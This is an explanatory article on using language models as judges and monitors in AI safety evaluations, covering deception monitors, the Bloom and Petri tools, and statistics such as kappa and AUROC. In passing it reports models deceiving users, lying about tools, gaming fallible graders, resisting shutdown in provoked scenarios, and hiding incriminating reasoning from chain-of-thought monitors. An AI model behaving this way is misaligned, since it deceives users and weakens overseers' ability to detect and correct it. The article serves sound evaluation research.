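# Using undocumented behaviours of foundation models as measuring instruments in AI safety

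## Model behaviours as measuring instruments

AI safety researchers often use one AI model to measure another. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the GPT-5 models, gives a typical example. OpenAI used a language model as a monitor to look for deception in a large set of conversations representative of everyday ChatGPT use. The monitor received each tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from an older model, o3, and about 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model. On a separate set of conversations already labelled deceptive or honest, 81% of the monitor's flags were right, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases.

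A reader who wants to know how often GPT-5 deceives people also needs to know something about the monitor, the language model that looks for deception in GPT-5's transcripts. A language model's ability to recognise deception is usually a by-product of general training. It is an undesigned behaviour, meaning a regular behaviour of a pretrained model that no one specified and no documentation guarantees. When a researcher uses such a behaviour to take measurements, the behaviour and the prompt or fitted readout that elicits it together form an instrument. The model being measured, here GPT-5, is the target model.

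These behaviours come from foundation models, which are large neural networks that a developer trains on a broad collection of text, images or both, and that people then adapt to many tasks. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of stored numbers it uses in its calculations. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. They change with each input, while the weights stay the same.

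Here, a model version is one particular set of weights, and a version change is any replacement, fine-tuning (further training) or compression of the model that an instrument depends on. Product names don't reliably identify versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights and different safeguards. One model can also have several versions. Anthropic takes "snapshots" of a model at various points in its training, each with its own weights, and OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for o3 come from the latest version of o3 and may differ slightly from those published at o3's launch.

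### Found, prompted and fitted

Some instruments use a model's existing behaviour without changing it. CLIP is a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) found that drawing a red circle around an object steers those scores toward the circled object, a behaviour CLIP's developers never set out to teach it.

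A judge, meaning a language model that scores another model's output, usually needs a prompt to elicit the behaviour. Someone has to specify what counts as an error, what form the answer should take and what material the judge receives. To check GPT-5's factual accuracy on two public sets of questions, OpenAI designed a procedure around a skill o3 already had. It prompted o3 to list every relevant factual claim in an answer, then passed the claims in batches of ten to another instance of o3, which looked them up with a browser and marked each one true, false or unsure.

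Researchers who use a probe build part of the instrument themselves. They fit a small classifier, usually a linear one, to the model's activations on labelled examples, and this fitting determines how the activations are interpreted.

Developers now also train some judges specifically for grading, and researchers train models to describe another model's activations in words, so "undesigned" is a matter of degree. The same is true of prompted judges. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) repeatedly refined the judge's set-up in *Bloom*, a tool for automated behavioural tests, after reading transcripts the judge had handled badly. Such training or tuning shapes a judge's scores on cases like those its makers worked with, but researchers still have to find out how it behaves on other cases.

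### Where the readings go

Many of the readings go into safety reports, which inform decisions about whether to release a model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI can forecast a model's misbehaviour. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies. GPT-5 Thinking, prompted as a grader, assigned every label. They forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools 198.2 times per 100,000 replies. The rate after release was 206.8, compared with 65 for the preceding model.

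The same grader produced both 198.2 and 206.8, so their closeness is evidence that the simulated conversations resembled the real ones, but not that the grader was accurate. A grader that mistook honest slips for lies would have done so in both sets of conversations, and the forecast would still have matched the outcome.

Other readings are used to intervene in live traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a misalignment monitor that covers all of the model's tool-using work for outside customers. The monitor is modelled on an internal system that pages staff who can stop a job. Classifiers can also block requests automatically, as those on Claude Fable 5.1 do in some high-risk domains.

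Researchers also use model-made labels as data for further studies. To test whether its simulated coding sessions were realistic, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had it pick the real one. The model chose the simulated session 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. This result supports conclusions about Astra's behaviour in the simulations, so if GPT-5.6 Sol is a poor detector, those conclusions are less reliable.

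Finally, a reading can serve as a reward in training. OpenAI scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts) and used the score as a training signal. Errors probably do the most harm here, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including responses the scorer has misjudged. OpenAI notes, in discussing the causes of deception, that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders. After the training, GPT-5's main non-reasoning model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test where GPT-4o had scored 0.145 (lower is better). If similar scorers produced both the reward and the test result, some of that improvement could be adaptation to the scorer.

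### The measurement terms, on 100 transcripts

Suppose a judge scores each of 100 transcripts from 1 to 10 for deception, and that people have read the same transcripts and found 10 deceptive.

| Judge's score | Deceptive, according to the readers | Not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| 4–6 | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| 1–3 | 1 | 63 | 64 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The construct is the property the measurement is meant to capture, here deception. The readers' verdicts are the reference labels used to check the judge. The threshold is the lowest score at which the judge's user flags a transcript. If the threshold is 7, the user flags 17 transcripts.

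Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of actual positives that the instrument labels correctly, here 8 of the 10 deceptive transcripts, or 80%. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that it labels correctly, here 81 of 90, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the remaining 9 of 90, or 10%. Even with these respectable figures, the judge labels 17% of the transcripts deceptive, compared with the readers' 10%, and more than half of its flags are wrong.

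Lowering the threshold to 4 raises sensitivity to 90% and the false-positive rate to 30%. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters and accepted that they would block some harmless requests.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive item scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. The table contains 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one deceptive and one honest transcript. If we treat scores in the same row as equal, the deceptive transcript scores higher in 711 pairs and ties in 153, so AUROC is (711 + 76.5) / 900 = 0.875. Random scoring would give 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing two judges, but it does not show how many false alarms to expect at a threshold of 7.

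The 81% from the GPT-5 report is precision, the share of flags that are right, rather than any of these quantities. Precision depends on how common deception is. If half of the conversations OpenAI used to check the monitor had been deceptive, 81% precision with 84% recall would imply a false-positive rate of about 20%. On real traffic the rate can have been at most about 2%, since the monitor flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5's responses in total. If it was 0.4%, roughly four in five of those flags would be right, but if it was 1%, only about half would be.

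If we run the imaginary judge a second time and it returns the same 100 scores, its reliability (the extent to which repeated readings of the same thing agree) is perfect, but it has also repeated its nine false alarms and two misses. Repetition cannot test validity, which is the extent to which the reading reflects the construct and not something correlated with it. For example, all 17 flagged transcripts might contain a failed web search. Models sometimes bluff after a failed search, so the scores would partly track deception. But the judge would flag more transcripts in a week when the search service was unstable, even if no model had become less honest.

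Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, build this distinction into a test procedure, though they call both halves together "reliability". They change a judge's prompt in ways that should not matter (typing errors, extra line breaks, synonyms) and measure how much its scoring shifts. They compare the judge with human ratings only if it passes this test. They accept anything under 0.1 on their index of variation across prompts. GPT-4o got 0.05 when it rated the relevance of summaries and 0.52 when it rated how engaging a dialogue was, so it makes little sense to call it a consistent or inconsistent judge without naming the scale.

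Reference labels also contain errors. OpenAI found that the grader it used for factual errors in everyday ChatGPT answers agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. It then reviewed the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had. That may well be right, and if so, the 75% figure understates the grader's accuracy. But the evidence for that accuracy then depends partly on OpenAI's own judgement of the disputed claims.

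### What a thermometer has

The mercury thermometer also started from a regularity that somebody noticed. Physical theory now explains why the column follows the temperature (mercury expands at a known rate when heated) and when it will stop doing so (mercury freezes at about −39 °C). The thermometer has a stated operating range, and its maker issues a new specification when the design changes.

There is at most a sketch of a theory for why the red circle works. Shtedritski and colleagues presume that CLIP learned the behaviour from circled pictures on the internet. They found a few such pictures in a public image collection but had no access to CLIP's full training data. Their guess is plausible, but it does not predict which images the circle will fail on.

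Operating ranges are just as hard to state, partly because the target model can drift out of them. Williams and colleagues point out that detecting deceptive or strategic behaviour often depends on the target model revealing its intent in its reasoning, which they think models generally do today. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. In the same report, a monitor that reads the chain of thought flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times on 54,218 simulated coding tasks, compared with 73 times for Sol. Part of that drop could be because Astra's reasoning gave the monitor less evidence. OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive acts are mostly visible in a model's actions anyway, which would limit this effect, but the two counts are not enough to tell how much of the drop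 came from better behaviour and how much from less revealing reasoning.

OpenAI warns readers that its graders change over time and that they should generally not compare scores across its reports. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's results on one set of tests for that reason. But OpenAI is measuring with its own graders, whereas an outside researcher who uses a model through an API can at best expect a notice that a new version exists. That notice will not cover a behaviour that the developer never documented.

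An unannounced change can cause a silent failure, in which the pipeline still returns well-formed numbers but they no longer mean what users think they mean. If a judge becomes stricter, its scores still fall between 1 and 10 and the software keeps running, whereas a judge that returned prose instead of a score would stop the software and somebody would fix it. Set-up mistakes can also cause silent failures. OpenAI published Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, on 3 September 2026 and corrected them on 22 September after finding a misconfiguration in the evaluation.

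Williams and colleagues made a larger error in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The forecast did not look odd beforehand (the one for extremist content was 1.3), and they found the error because they ran the same graders again on real traffic.

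## How a language model grades a transcript

A judge call is one request to a language model to score a piece of text. Suppose a user tells a chatbot over five turns that they communicate with their pet by telepathy, and the chatbot encourages the idea. Gupta and colleagues use this case to illustrate delusional sycophancy, in which a model validates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of bringing the conversation back to reality. A researcher measuring how often the chatbot does this needs a score for each conversation. Producing that score takes several steps, and any of them can change the result.

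### The steps of a judge call

First, the researcher's software writes the conversation as text and marks who said what. *Scorers*, a documentation page for an early version of the auditing tool Petri, describes giving the judge transcripts in XML, which labels each part with tags, because this makes the judge's citations more reliable. The researcher also decides what to leave out. A judge may reach a different verdict if it sees the chatbot's chain of thought as well as its replies.

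The software then adds a rubric, which lists what to look for and defines each score. In Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the current version of Bloom, a language model drafts the rubric from the researcher's description of the behaviour. The draft defines scores of 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10 for that behaviour, and the researcher can edit it before running anything. A badly drafted rubric can shift all the scores together.

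Bloom's judge gives scores from 1 to 10, but *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that language models' scores agreed best with people's on a scale from 0 to 5. A judge may not be able to use all the numbers on a finer scale consistently.

The judge writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software selects one. The temperature setting controls how random the selection is. At 1 the software samples according to the model's probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token. Petri's judge also writes a justification that cites particular messages, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. This helps a person check the score, but the justification is also generated text and may not describe what led to the score.

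Next, a short script extracts the number but does not record how close the decision was. If the judge assigned probabilities of 51% to 7 and 49% to 6, the result at temperature 0 is 7.

Finally, the researcher compares each score with a threshold and reports the share of conversations at or above it. With a threshold of 7, which Bloom's developers used for their published results, the conversation with the near-tie between 6 and 7 counts as a full case of delusional sycophancy. The threshold also has to suit the rubric. Petri Bloom's rubrics put 5, 6 and 7 in the same band, so a researcher who kept the old threshold would count a 7 but not a 5 or 6, even though all three describe the same level of behaviour.

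### Choosing between two answers

A judge can score one answer at a time (pointwise judging) or compare two answers and pick the better one (pairwise judging). Pairwise judging is useful when scores bunch together. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), scores on the chatbot test MT-Bench averaged 9.58 out of 10 across models and runs, which leaves little room to tell good models apart.

A judge may pick a winner even when it has almost no preference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of answers to 29 questions and separately score each answer from 1 to 10, repeating each comparison and each scoring 50 times. The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet both judges usually named a winner in the comparisons, although they could have called a tie. Yagubyan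 concludes that pairwise judging amplifies weak or nonexistent preferences. Some of those choices could be sound, since two answers that both deserve a 9 can still differ in quality. The conclusion is more convincing for the questions on which the judges also changed their verdicts between repetitions.

Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar checked judgements of machine-written summaries for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no ranking fits all its verdicts. The average violation rate was low, at 0.8–4.1%, but 33–67% of the documents had at least one cycle.

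The main limitation of a pairwise verdict for safety measurement is that it is relative. It can show that one model deceived a user less than another did, but not whether either model deceived the user at all. Reporting the share of conversations that contain deception requires pointwise scores, which Bloom and Petri both produce.

### How Bloom turns a description into a rate

Anthropic released Bloom as an open-source tool in December 2025. The researcher supplies a "seed", a configuration file that contains a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts, and settings such as which models to use. Bloom then runs four stages:

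1. Understanding: a language model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of the behaviour and how it comes about.
2. Ideation: a model invents scenarios to draw the behaviour out. Each one specifies the situation, the simulated user and the target model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the conversation).
3. Rollout: a model plays the user and simulates the results of any tools, while the target model responds. Bloom's developers call each resulting conversation a rollout.
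4. Judgment: the judge scores each rollout from 1 to 10 for how much the target model showed the behaviour, and also scores secondary qualities such as realism. A "meta-judge" then writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts with a behaviour score of 7 or higher. Gupta and colleagues measured it for 16 models and four behaviours. They ran three sets of 100 rollouts for each pairing of model and behaviour, and used Claude Opus 4.1 in every evaluating role. For self-preservation, meaning attempts to resist shutdown or modification, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.1 itself and 0.10 for the newer Claude Opus 4.5.

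The 0.85 is the rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 resisted shutdown in scenarios that a language model wrote to provoke that behaviour. It is not the rate in ordinary conversations, and other provocations would give a different one. The result also depends on which model plays the user. Gupta and colleagues tested this on a model instructed to become peppier as a conversation went on, keeping the scenarios and the judge the same. When GPT-5 played the user, the peppy model scored only about one point higher than the normal one, but with other models in that role the gap was about six points. Because results depend so much on the set-up, Bloom's developers ask users to cite the seed with every result.

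Comparisons between target models are somewhat more reliable. In a test of whether four Claude models favoured themselves when acting as neutral judges, the ranking stayed fairly stable when the developers changed the number of example transcripts or the length of the conversation. It was less stable when they changed how much reasoning the evaluating model did, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased.

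### What 40 transcripts can show

To compare Bloom's judge with people, the developers hand-labelled 40 rollouts that covered 12 behaviours and the whole range of scores. They then had 11 candidate judges score the same rollouts and computed the Spearman correlation between each judge's scores and the human ones. The correlation is 1 if the judge and the people rank the transcripts in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Weaker candidates included GPT-5, at 0.47, and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, at 0.23.

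Forty transcripts are enough to tell a good judge from a poor one. If we treat them as a random sample, the approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.72 to 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.1 and −0.09 to 0.51 for GPT-OSS-120B. The order of the top two judges is less certain, because the interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.54 to 0.87, overlaps with the one for Claude Opus 4.1.

Forty transcripts are too few for conclusions about any one behaviour, since each behaviour has only three or four on average. The small sample also leaves the error rate at the threshold uncertain. If 13 of the transcripts were clear cases, a judge that misses one such case in five would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 13 and appearing flawless.

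Adding the same amount to every score also leaves a correlation unchanged, so a judge that scored every transcript two points higher would have the same correlation but flag many more transcripts. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Claude Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed most consistently on the low and high groups, and the developers found no systematic error in the few cases where one gave a low score and the other a high one.

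Bloom's developers had refined the judge prompts on the failures of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two models that scored best, and they think this probably explains part of those models' lead over the other judges. They did not tune the prompts to the 40 test transcripts, which they labelled only after they had finished refining. Still, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.86 with prompts that suit it, and GPT-5 might do considerably better than its 0.47 with prompts refined on its own mistakes.

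The developers' other check used "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately alter to have a known trait. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 a system prompt that called for one of ten odd behaviours, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects, and hid that prompt from the judge. With 50 rollouts per model and three repetitions, Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the normal one on nine of the ten traits. For defending objects, the elicitation rate was near zero in the normal model and about 70% in the altered one. The exception was self-promotion. After reading the transcripts, the developers concluded that the normal model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

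This is good evidence that Bloom as a whole can detect a strong trait. It is weaker evidence about borderline behaviour, because a model instructed to behave in a certain way tends to do so fairly obviously.

### Asking the same judge again

Gupta and colleagues tested repeatability by having judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models were extremely consistent, and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed a score. GPT-5's scores varied far more, especially for self-preservation and for unfaithful reasoning (stated reasoning that does not match what the model does). They varied most when GPT-5 judged without extended reasoning. Transcripts with higher average scores also had more variable scores.

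Variation in the judge's scores near the threshold can distort the elicitation rate, because the errors may not cancel out. Suppose that, out of 100 transcripts, 10 deserve a 7, 30 deserve a 6 and the rest deserve much less. If the judge confuses 6 and 7 a fifth of the time, six of the 6s become 7s and two of the 7s become 6s. With a threshold of 7, the elicitation rate is then 14% instead of 10%.

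Pairwise verdicts also vary. Yagubyan defined a question's flip rate as the share of its 50 verdicts that differed from the most common one. The flip rate averaged 13.6% across the two judges, but the instability was concentrated in a minority of questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge had eight questions above 20%. The highest flip rate was 56%; rates above 50% are possible because a tie counts as a third verdict.

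A flip rate understates how often two runs disagree. If 45 of 50 verdicts favour answer A, the flip rate is 10%, but two verdicts picked at random will disagree about 18% of the time. In general, the rate of disagreement is between one and two times the flip rate, so an average flip rate of 13.6% means that two runs disagree between 13.6% and 27% of the time.

Yagubyan's test was hard. It used pairs of answers that were both good (the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10), a temperature of 1, and two small judges from a single developer. Yagubyan also shuffled the answers between repetitions, so some flips may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. Judges should flip less often when one answer is clearly better.

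At temperature 0, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan thinks the remaining flips probably come from the provider's servers. Computers round when they add long lists of numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of addition, which can change with how a server groups incoming requests. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one the judge outputs, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

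*Pinned and Still Unstable* found a similar amount of remaining disagreement in a much larger set of comparisons. Its judges ran at temperature 0 with a fixed model version, and each made the same comparisons ten times. Two runs disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons in Arena-Hard and 5.3% in AlpacaEval 2, both public tests of chatbot answers. The verdict never changed in about seven in eight comparisons. In the others, two runs disagreed roughly 39% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

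Researchers can reduce this variation by taking a majority vote over several runs. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority verdict across all 50 runs in 86.6% of cases. Using three verdicts raised this to about 90%, and reaching 95% required 11. For the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% required 15 verdicts. A majority vote only recovers the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

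Petri Bloom's option for repeated runs repeats the whole scenario, so the target model may behave differently each time. By default, it averages the scores. If a target model scores 9 in one run and 3 in another, the average is 6, and a researcher with a threshold of 7 would miss the serious case. The average also combines variation in the target model with variation in the judge. To measure the judge's variation alone, a researcher has to score the same transcript several times, as Bloom's developers did.

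### Separating the judge from what it grades

Scores can differ because the judge is inconsistent or because the texts differ in quality. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, can separate the two. A low exam mark may likewise mean a weak student or a hard question. If many students answer the same questions, a statistician can estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty.

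In their study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Choi and colleagues treat the graded texts as the students, and the judge's original prompt and three trivially altered versions of it as the questions. They use a formula called the graded response model for the probability that a text receives a score of at least k:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the text's underlying quality, which is the same for all four prompts. Each prompt has its own βₖ, the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring k or more, and its own α, which determines how steeply that probability rises around βₖ.

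For example, let α be 2 and β₄ be 0.5. A text with a quality of 0.5 then has a 50% chance of scoring at least 4, and a text with a quality of 1.5 has an 88% chance. If a typing error in the prompt moves β₄ to 1, the first text's chance drops to 27%, although the text is the same. With enough texts, a researcher can use the fitted model to separate the effect of a prompt, which shifts the scores of all the texts, from differences between the texts, which persist under every prompt.

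Choi and colleagues then calculate two measures of consistency. The first is an index of variation across prompts. For each version of the prompt, they calculate how widely θ varies among texts that received the same score. They then divide the standard deviation of this spread across versions by its mean, and the result should not exceed 0.1. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of the variance in estimated θ that reflects real differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates. They require at least 0.7. If only the index is too high, the judge is sensitive to wording, and a better prompt may help. If marginal reliability is low, the judge has trouble telling the texts apart at all.

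None of the seven judges tested passed on every criterion. All seven did badly when rating whether a dialogue was understandable, with marginal reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53. This may be partly due to the task. The scale had only two values, and if nearly all the dialogues were understandable, the judges had little difference to detect.

The results for judges of AI-generated images show that a judge can be highly reliable in one respect and still have little validity. Marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, so with a fixed prompt the judges could order the images consistently. But the index of variation ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, always above the limit, and the judges' scores had almost no correlation with human scores, compared with correlations mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 on the text tasks. The image judges were apparently measuring something fairly stable other than what people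 mean by image quality.

More detailed instructions often made judges less sensitive to wording. GPT-4o's index for the naturalness of a dialogue fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a detailed prompt, and to 0.01 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Choi and colleagues recommend both changes, but adding step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's index on all five dialogue criteria. Changing the scale mainly affected marginal reliability. For naturalness, GPT-4o's marginal reliability rose from 0.57 on a three-point scale to 0.95 on a five-point scale, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain across the judges.

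The "quality" in this model is only what a judge's scores have in common across the four prompts. If a judge favours longer answers under every wording, the model will count length as quality. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet capture biases of this kind. Their model also has no separate term for variation between runs. They set the temperature to 0 to make the outputs deterministic, but scores can still vary at that setting, so some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may be chance.

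Measures like marginal reliability also depend on which texts the judge receives. In Yagubyan's study, the judges' own inconsistency accounted for 44.7% of the variance in pointwise scores. The share was this high because the answers were all good, which left little other variance. The inconsistency amounted to a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. On transcripts whose true scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the same inconsistency would make up only about 4% of the variance, though it could still move a transcript's score across a threshold of 7.

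### Which judges Petri and Bloom use now

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, searches for many kinds of misbehaviour at once, whereas Bloom measures one in depth. An "auditor" model acts out a scenario with the target model, and a judge scores the transcript on up to 38 built-in dimensions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used three judges from different developers (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1), each of which scored every transcript once. With 181 scenarios and two auditors, this produced 1,086 sets of scores for each target model. Using several judges reduces the effect of each judge's quirks but cannot remove errors they share. Anthropic advises readers to use the scores mainly for comparison, because their absolute level depends on how many scenarios give the target model a chance to misbehave.

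Anthropic has since integrated Bloom with Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, as IT Brief Australia reported in May 2026. According to Meridian Labs, Petri's judge function now also scores Bloom's transcripts. Users choose the judge model for each tool, and most of the examples in the documentation use Claude Opus 4.6. According to third-party notes titled *Petri*, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together for its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

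The correlation of 0.86 with human scores was measured with Claude Opus 4.1 and the original judge prompts. A Bloom run today will usually use a newer model, Petri's judge prompt and a newly generated rubric, so the figure does not apply to it. A researcher who wants a comparable figure for that combination has to label a new set of transcripts.

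## Checking judges against human labels

Once people and a judge have labelled the same texts, the simplest summary is raw agreement, the share of texts on which their labels match. Raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If 90% of a chatbot's replies are harmless, a judge that always answers "harmless" agrees with people 90% of the time. At a threshold of 7, the imaginary judge that scored 100 transcripts for deception catches eight of the ten deceptive ones and agrees with the human readers on 89 transcripts overall. A judge that always answered "honest" would agree with them on 90, despite catching none of the deceptive ones.

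### Correcting for chance

The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa (κ), which compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

"By chance" means that the judge and the people assign labels independently, each keeping their own overall proportions. The first judge answers "harmless" 100% of the time and the people do so 90% of the time, so pₑ = (1 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. The deception judge flags 17 of the 100 transcripts and the readers flag 10, so pₑ = (0.17 × 0.10) + (0.83 × 0.90) = 0.764. The observed agreement is 0.89, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

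*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with long-term memory, had Claude Sonnet 3.5 and a human annotator each assess whether an agent's memory had made its response unsafe. They agreed on 90.6% of 855 items, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the annotator on 90.5%. Claude flagged all 81 cases that the annotator found and 80 others, so about half of its flags were wrong. The counts give a kappa of 0.62.

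Rare labels also cause problems for kappa, which can fall even when the judge's error rates stay the same. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the deception judge has a kappa of 0.70 if half the transcripts are deceptive, 0.53 if a tenth are, and 0.12 if one in a hundred is. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) calls this the kappa paradox and explains that when one label dominates, the agreement expected by chance approaches the observed agreement, so small changes in either can swing kappa widely, even below zero.

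*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa for this reason and reports two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. But these bring back the original problem. In the example where 90% of replies are harmless, the judge that always answers "harmless" gets a PABAK of 0.80 and an AC1 of 0.89.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the average of sensitivity and specificity, which does not depend on how common each label is. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, and the deception judge scores 0.85 on any mix of transcripts. They compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% violated a safety policy:

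| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76% | 57% |
| Specificity | 85% | 92% |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Kappa (calculated from their counts) | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Judge A is better for comparing models, even though judge B has higher raw agreement and kappa. If two models' true violation rates differ by 10 percentage points, judge A will show a difference of about 6.1 points on average and judge B about 4.9. A team that has to investigate every flag might prefer judge B, because it raised 69 false alarms and judge A raised 133.

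### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgements. The judges compared pairs of answers from three public benchmarks. MT-Bench records which answer human experts preferred, JudgeBench records which one is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. The study's three protocols measured agreement with the benchmark's labels, consistency over three to five repetitions, and bias toward an answer's position or length.

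On MT-Bench, the judges matched the experts 79–85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38–0.51. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for this gap, can explain only a small part of it. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be about one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them. If so, the best judge's kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement over all pairs, and many of the judges' errors were on pairs that the experts considered equally good. That would fit Yagubyan's finding that judges usually name a winner even when they score two answers almost the same.

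A judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench kappas were so close together that small differences could move a judge several places, but on JudgeBench they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The study included the three models reportedly used together as Petri judges for Claude Mythos Preview. Their JudgeBench kappas were 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.84 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' extended reasoning, so GPT-5.4 in particular might do better in normal use.

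Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers measure it by presenting each pair of answers in both orders and checking whether the judge picks the same answer both times. Averaged across the judges tested, swapping the order changed 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. The rates were 3.8% and 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 12.7% and 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini.

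Judges can be very consistent and still be biased by the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability on MT-Bench (0.992 out of 1), but swapping the answers changed 18.9% of its verdicts there and 36.7% on JudgeBench. A judge that always chose the first answer would have perfect test–retest reliability, even though its verdicts would not depend on what the answers said.

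Norman and colleagues also report position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer in one position. For Qwen 3 8B this was 0.192, which should mean that one position won about 69% or 31% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the swap results, because if swapping the answers changes 18.9% of verdicts, a preference for one position can move its share by at most about 9.5 percentage points. Ties may explain the mismatch. Neither position wins a tie, so a judge that called many ties would appear biased on this measure. The share of verdicts that change after a swap is easier to interpret.

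Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of quality. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between two answers. The highest correlation was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that length bias is now small under an ordinary pairwise rubric, but caution that other rubrics may give different results. Even for this rubric the evidence is indirect, because the correlation does not separate length from quality. If the longer answers on MT-Bench tended to be worse, a judge's preference for better answers could offset a bias toward length and leave the correlation near zero. A more direct test would be to pad an answer with text that adds nothing and check whether the verdict changes.

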